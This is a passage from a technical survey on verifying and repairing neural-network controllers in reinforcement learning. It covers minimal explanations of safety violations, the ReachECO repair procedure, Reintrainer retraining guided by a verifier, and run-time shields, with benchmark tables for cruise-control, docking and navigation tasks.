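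In one eight-step GridWorld run, 5 of the 64 input values were enough to determine the whole path. These values were part of the agent's starting position and one sensor reading at step 6. An explanation like this helps with diagnosis because if a violation depends on a reading that T barely constrains, that part of the environment model is the first thing to check.

The two faster methods do not always find the smallest explanation, because they ignore what later steps imply about earlier ones. Suppose an agent reads a number that is 0 or 1 and never falls, and the agent acts differently on each value. If it reads 0 twice, fixing the second reading is enough, because the first must then have been 0 too, but both methods would list both readings. That explanation is still valid, but larger than the paper's definition requires. GridWorld has this kind of link between steps, because the reading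 for an obstacle ahead cannot fall as the agent moves towards it.

Faster methods that don't prove their explanations correct did badly. Bassan and colleagues used two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, to select as many inputs as the verified explanation contained. The selected inputs were valid explanations in 2% to 23% of cases for single decisions, and in almost none for runs of five steps or more.

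### Why a local fix can fail

Correcting an action in a closed loop changes the next state, where the network may make another mistake, whereas correcting a classifier's output for one image leaves the other images unchanged. With c = 2.5 and a starting state of 1, the running example reaches −3.375 at step 3, and a push of 3.375 then takes it to 5.0625. Reducing that push to 3.35 brings the next state to exactly 5, which is still safe. But at 5 the network applies a push of −5, which takes the state to −7.5. A correction also affects every other run that passes through the corrected state, including runs that were safe before.

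Sometimes no action at the failing step can prevent the failure. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car with a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 50 m/s collides during the third 0.1-second step, even under full braking. The mistake was an earlier action that let the car get so close at that speed.

### Repair from failed reachability analysis

ReachECO, the repair procedure that Kresse and colleagues introduce, looks for that earlier action. It applies to the controllers described earlier that assign one fixed action to each box of states, called a policy cell. It works as follows:

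1. It computes the reachable boxes one step at a time. For each box, it checks that the controller's action avoids the unsafe set until the next decision and does not lead into any state already known to be losing. At first, the known losing set may contain only the unsafe states.
2. If a box fails, the procedure tries other actions there.
3. If none works, it moves back to the box that led there and looks for actions that stay safe for two steps. It keeps moving back, adding one step each time. After each action, every possible next box must also have a safe action.
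4. It stores the safe choices it finds as a constraint on the controller's future behaviour. It keeps all of them, because a choice that solves one failure may conflict with the solution to another.
5. A solver picks one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints, preferring actions close to the original. If the constraints conflict, the procedure moves further back in time.
6. It updates the controller and repeats the reachability analysis from the first step that the change could affect.

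The procedure adds a box to the losing set if every available action from it leads to states already known to be losing. Later searches reject actions that lead into this set, so they don't explore the same dead ends again. The procedure stops when it has proved safety for the chosen number of steps or forever. If it reaches the starting states without finding a solution, it returns "unknown".

Any controller that ReachECO returns as repaired has passed the full reachability analysis. Kresse and colleagues also prove that the procedure always finishes. It finds a repair whenever there is one that the over-approximate analysis can verify, provided the search tries the necessary actions and the solver doesn't run out of time. An "unknown" result therefore doesn't rule out a repair.

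The tested controllers are networks that compile exactly into logic circuits. The repair adds a small circuit that changes the controller's output only in the selected cells.

ReachECO produced a proven controller in all nine cases tested, although one needed no repair. Five were cruise controllers, which had collided in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. After repair, none collided in 1,000 runs each, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The table compares methods on starting gaps of up to 100 metres. Supervised retraining teaches the network to brake in the states where verification failed. REASSURE adds a local patch to a ReLU network. STLGym retrains the agent with a reward based on how close it came to violating the requirement.

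| Method | Losing set given? | Safety proved? | Time | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Supervised retraining, same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Supervised retraining, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | Yes | Verifier does not support the patched network | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only alternative | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
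| STLGym, ReLU network | No | No, still collides | 47 s | 41.4% |

The ReLU network was already safer than most of the other controllers, which partly explains REASSURE's small changes. ReachECO also benefited from human knowledge, because without the losing set it had to be given full braking as the action to try. With 11 candidate actions instead of one, the search was feasible only for gaps of up to 30 metres, because larger gaps require looking at least 11 steps ahead. At 30 metres, learning the losing set during the search cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds.

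Three controllers were for spacecraft docking, with a larger starting region than the competition benchmark that CORA could not verify. All three were newly trained; none was the competition's own network. Proving that they obey the speed limit until they dock took between 15 minutes and a little over an hour, and the analysis covered more than 850 steps. One controller needed no changes, one needed changes in 5 cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of its total. Before those changes, the third controller broke the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting region.

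The ninth controller was the steering agent that had no collisions in 1,000 runs. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. Some of those changes may alter behaviour that was already safe, which is acceptable if the agent still performs its task. All three benchmarks have at most four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the main remaining challenge.

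### Retraining guided by the verifier

Retraining works with ordinary networks and doesn't require a controller made of cells. Reintrainer, which Yang and colleagues built around their verifier Reinfier, alternates between training and verification. When a property fails, the tool measures how far the agent is from satisfying it. Suppose the output must be above 0 whenever the input is positive. If the verifier can prove only that the output is above −5, the gap is 5. If it can prove that the output is above −2 after more training, the gap is 2.

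The tool then adjusts the reward. It gives a violation a larger penalty the deeper the state lies inside the region where the property applies, and it measures this depth with more weight on inputs that strongly affect the network's output. For properties over several steps, the tool also assigns part of the penalty to earlier actions. Training resumes with the new reward, and the cycle ends when the verifier has proved every property and training has converged.

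The guarantee comes entirely from the final verification. The cycle may never end, and each round requires more training and another verification. Retraining can also change the agent's action in any state, so earlier proofs about other properties no longer apply.

Yang and colleagues tested seven networks on six control tasks, with one property per task. All seven networks satisfied their property after training with Reintrainer, compared with three after ordinary training and three after Trainify, an earlier method that uses counterexamples to refine how it divides the state space. The properties for three of the tasks concern single decisions, such as that a car moving right at high speed at the bottom of a valley should not accelerate left.

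The Reintrainer paper reports that its method also earned significantly more reward in every case, but its table doesn't support this. On three networks, all the methods earned identical rewards. On the pendulum task, Reintrainer averaged −133 and ordinary training −143, but individual attempts varied by about 86, so the difference could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also state that modifying the reward in their way does not change which policy is best. If so, the method can help an agent learn a safe policy that already earns the most reward, but it cannot help when the agent would earn more by violating the property. That case requires a different reward or an outside constraint.

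### Replacing actions at run time

A shield is a separate program that checks the agent's actions while it runs and replaces those that would violate the requirement, without changing the network. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and found none that behaved safely on every possible input. A shield prevented all collisions in their tests on the simpler task, Particle World. But checking every decision made the agent 31 to 40 times slower, even though the shield replaced at most 11% of its actions.

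They switch the shield on only where the agent might fail. A sampling tool divides the input space into regions that look safe and regions that contain failures. The verifier Marabou then checks the regions that look safe and reclassifies as unsafe any in which it finds a counterexample. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions per agent in Particle World, and searching that many for the current input is slow. A clustering step therefore combines them into fewer, larger regions. The larger regions include some safe inputs, so the shield runs more often than necessary, but it never misses an unsafe region.

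| | Particle World | Mapless navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions checked by the shield | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Slowdown with the shield on only where needed | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent on a 160-processor cluster, but it only has to run once for each trained agent. For mapless navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step to save time, so that guarantee is only probabilistic.

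Even with full verification, the guarantee covers only the requirement given to the shield. If that requirement concerns single actions, the shield doesn't ensure that a safe action will remain available later. A shield that rejects only actions causing a collision in the next 0.1 seconds would let the car in the earlier example keep its speed until the gap was too short for any action to be safe. Fast cars and spacecraft have this problem, but a slow robot that can always stop does not.

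To rule it out, the shield needs a set of safe states in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. Kresse and colleagues call this a controlled invariant set, and a control barrier function is one way to describe it. For the car, the set contains the states where the gap exceeds the stopping distance. The shield must reject any action that leaves the set, even if no collision would follow for several steps. The verifier must apply the same rule when determining where to switch the shield off. Otherwise, the unshielded agent could drive into a state from which the shield can no longer prevent a collision.
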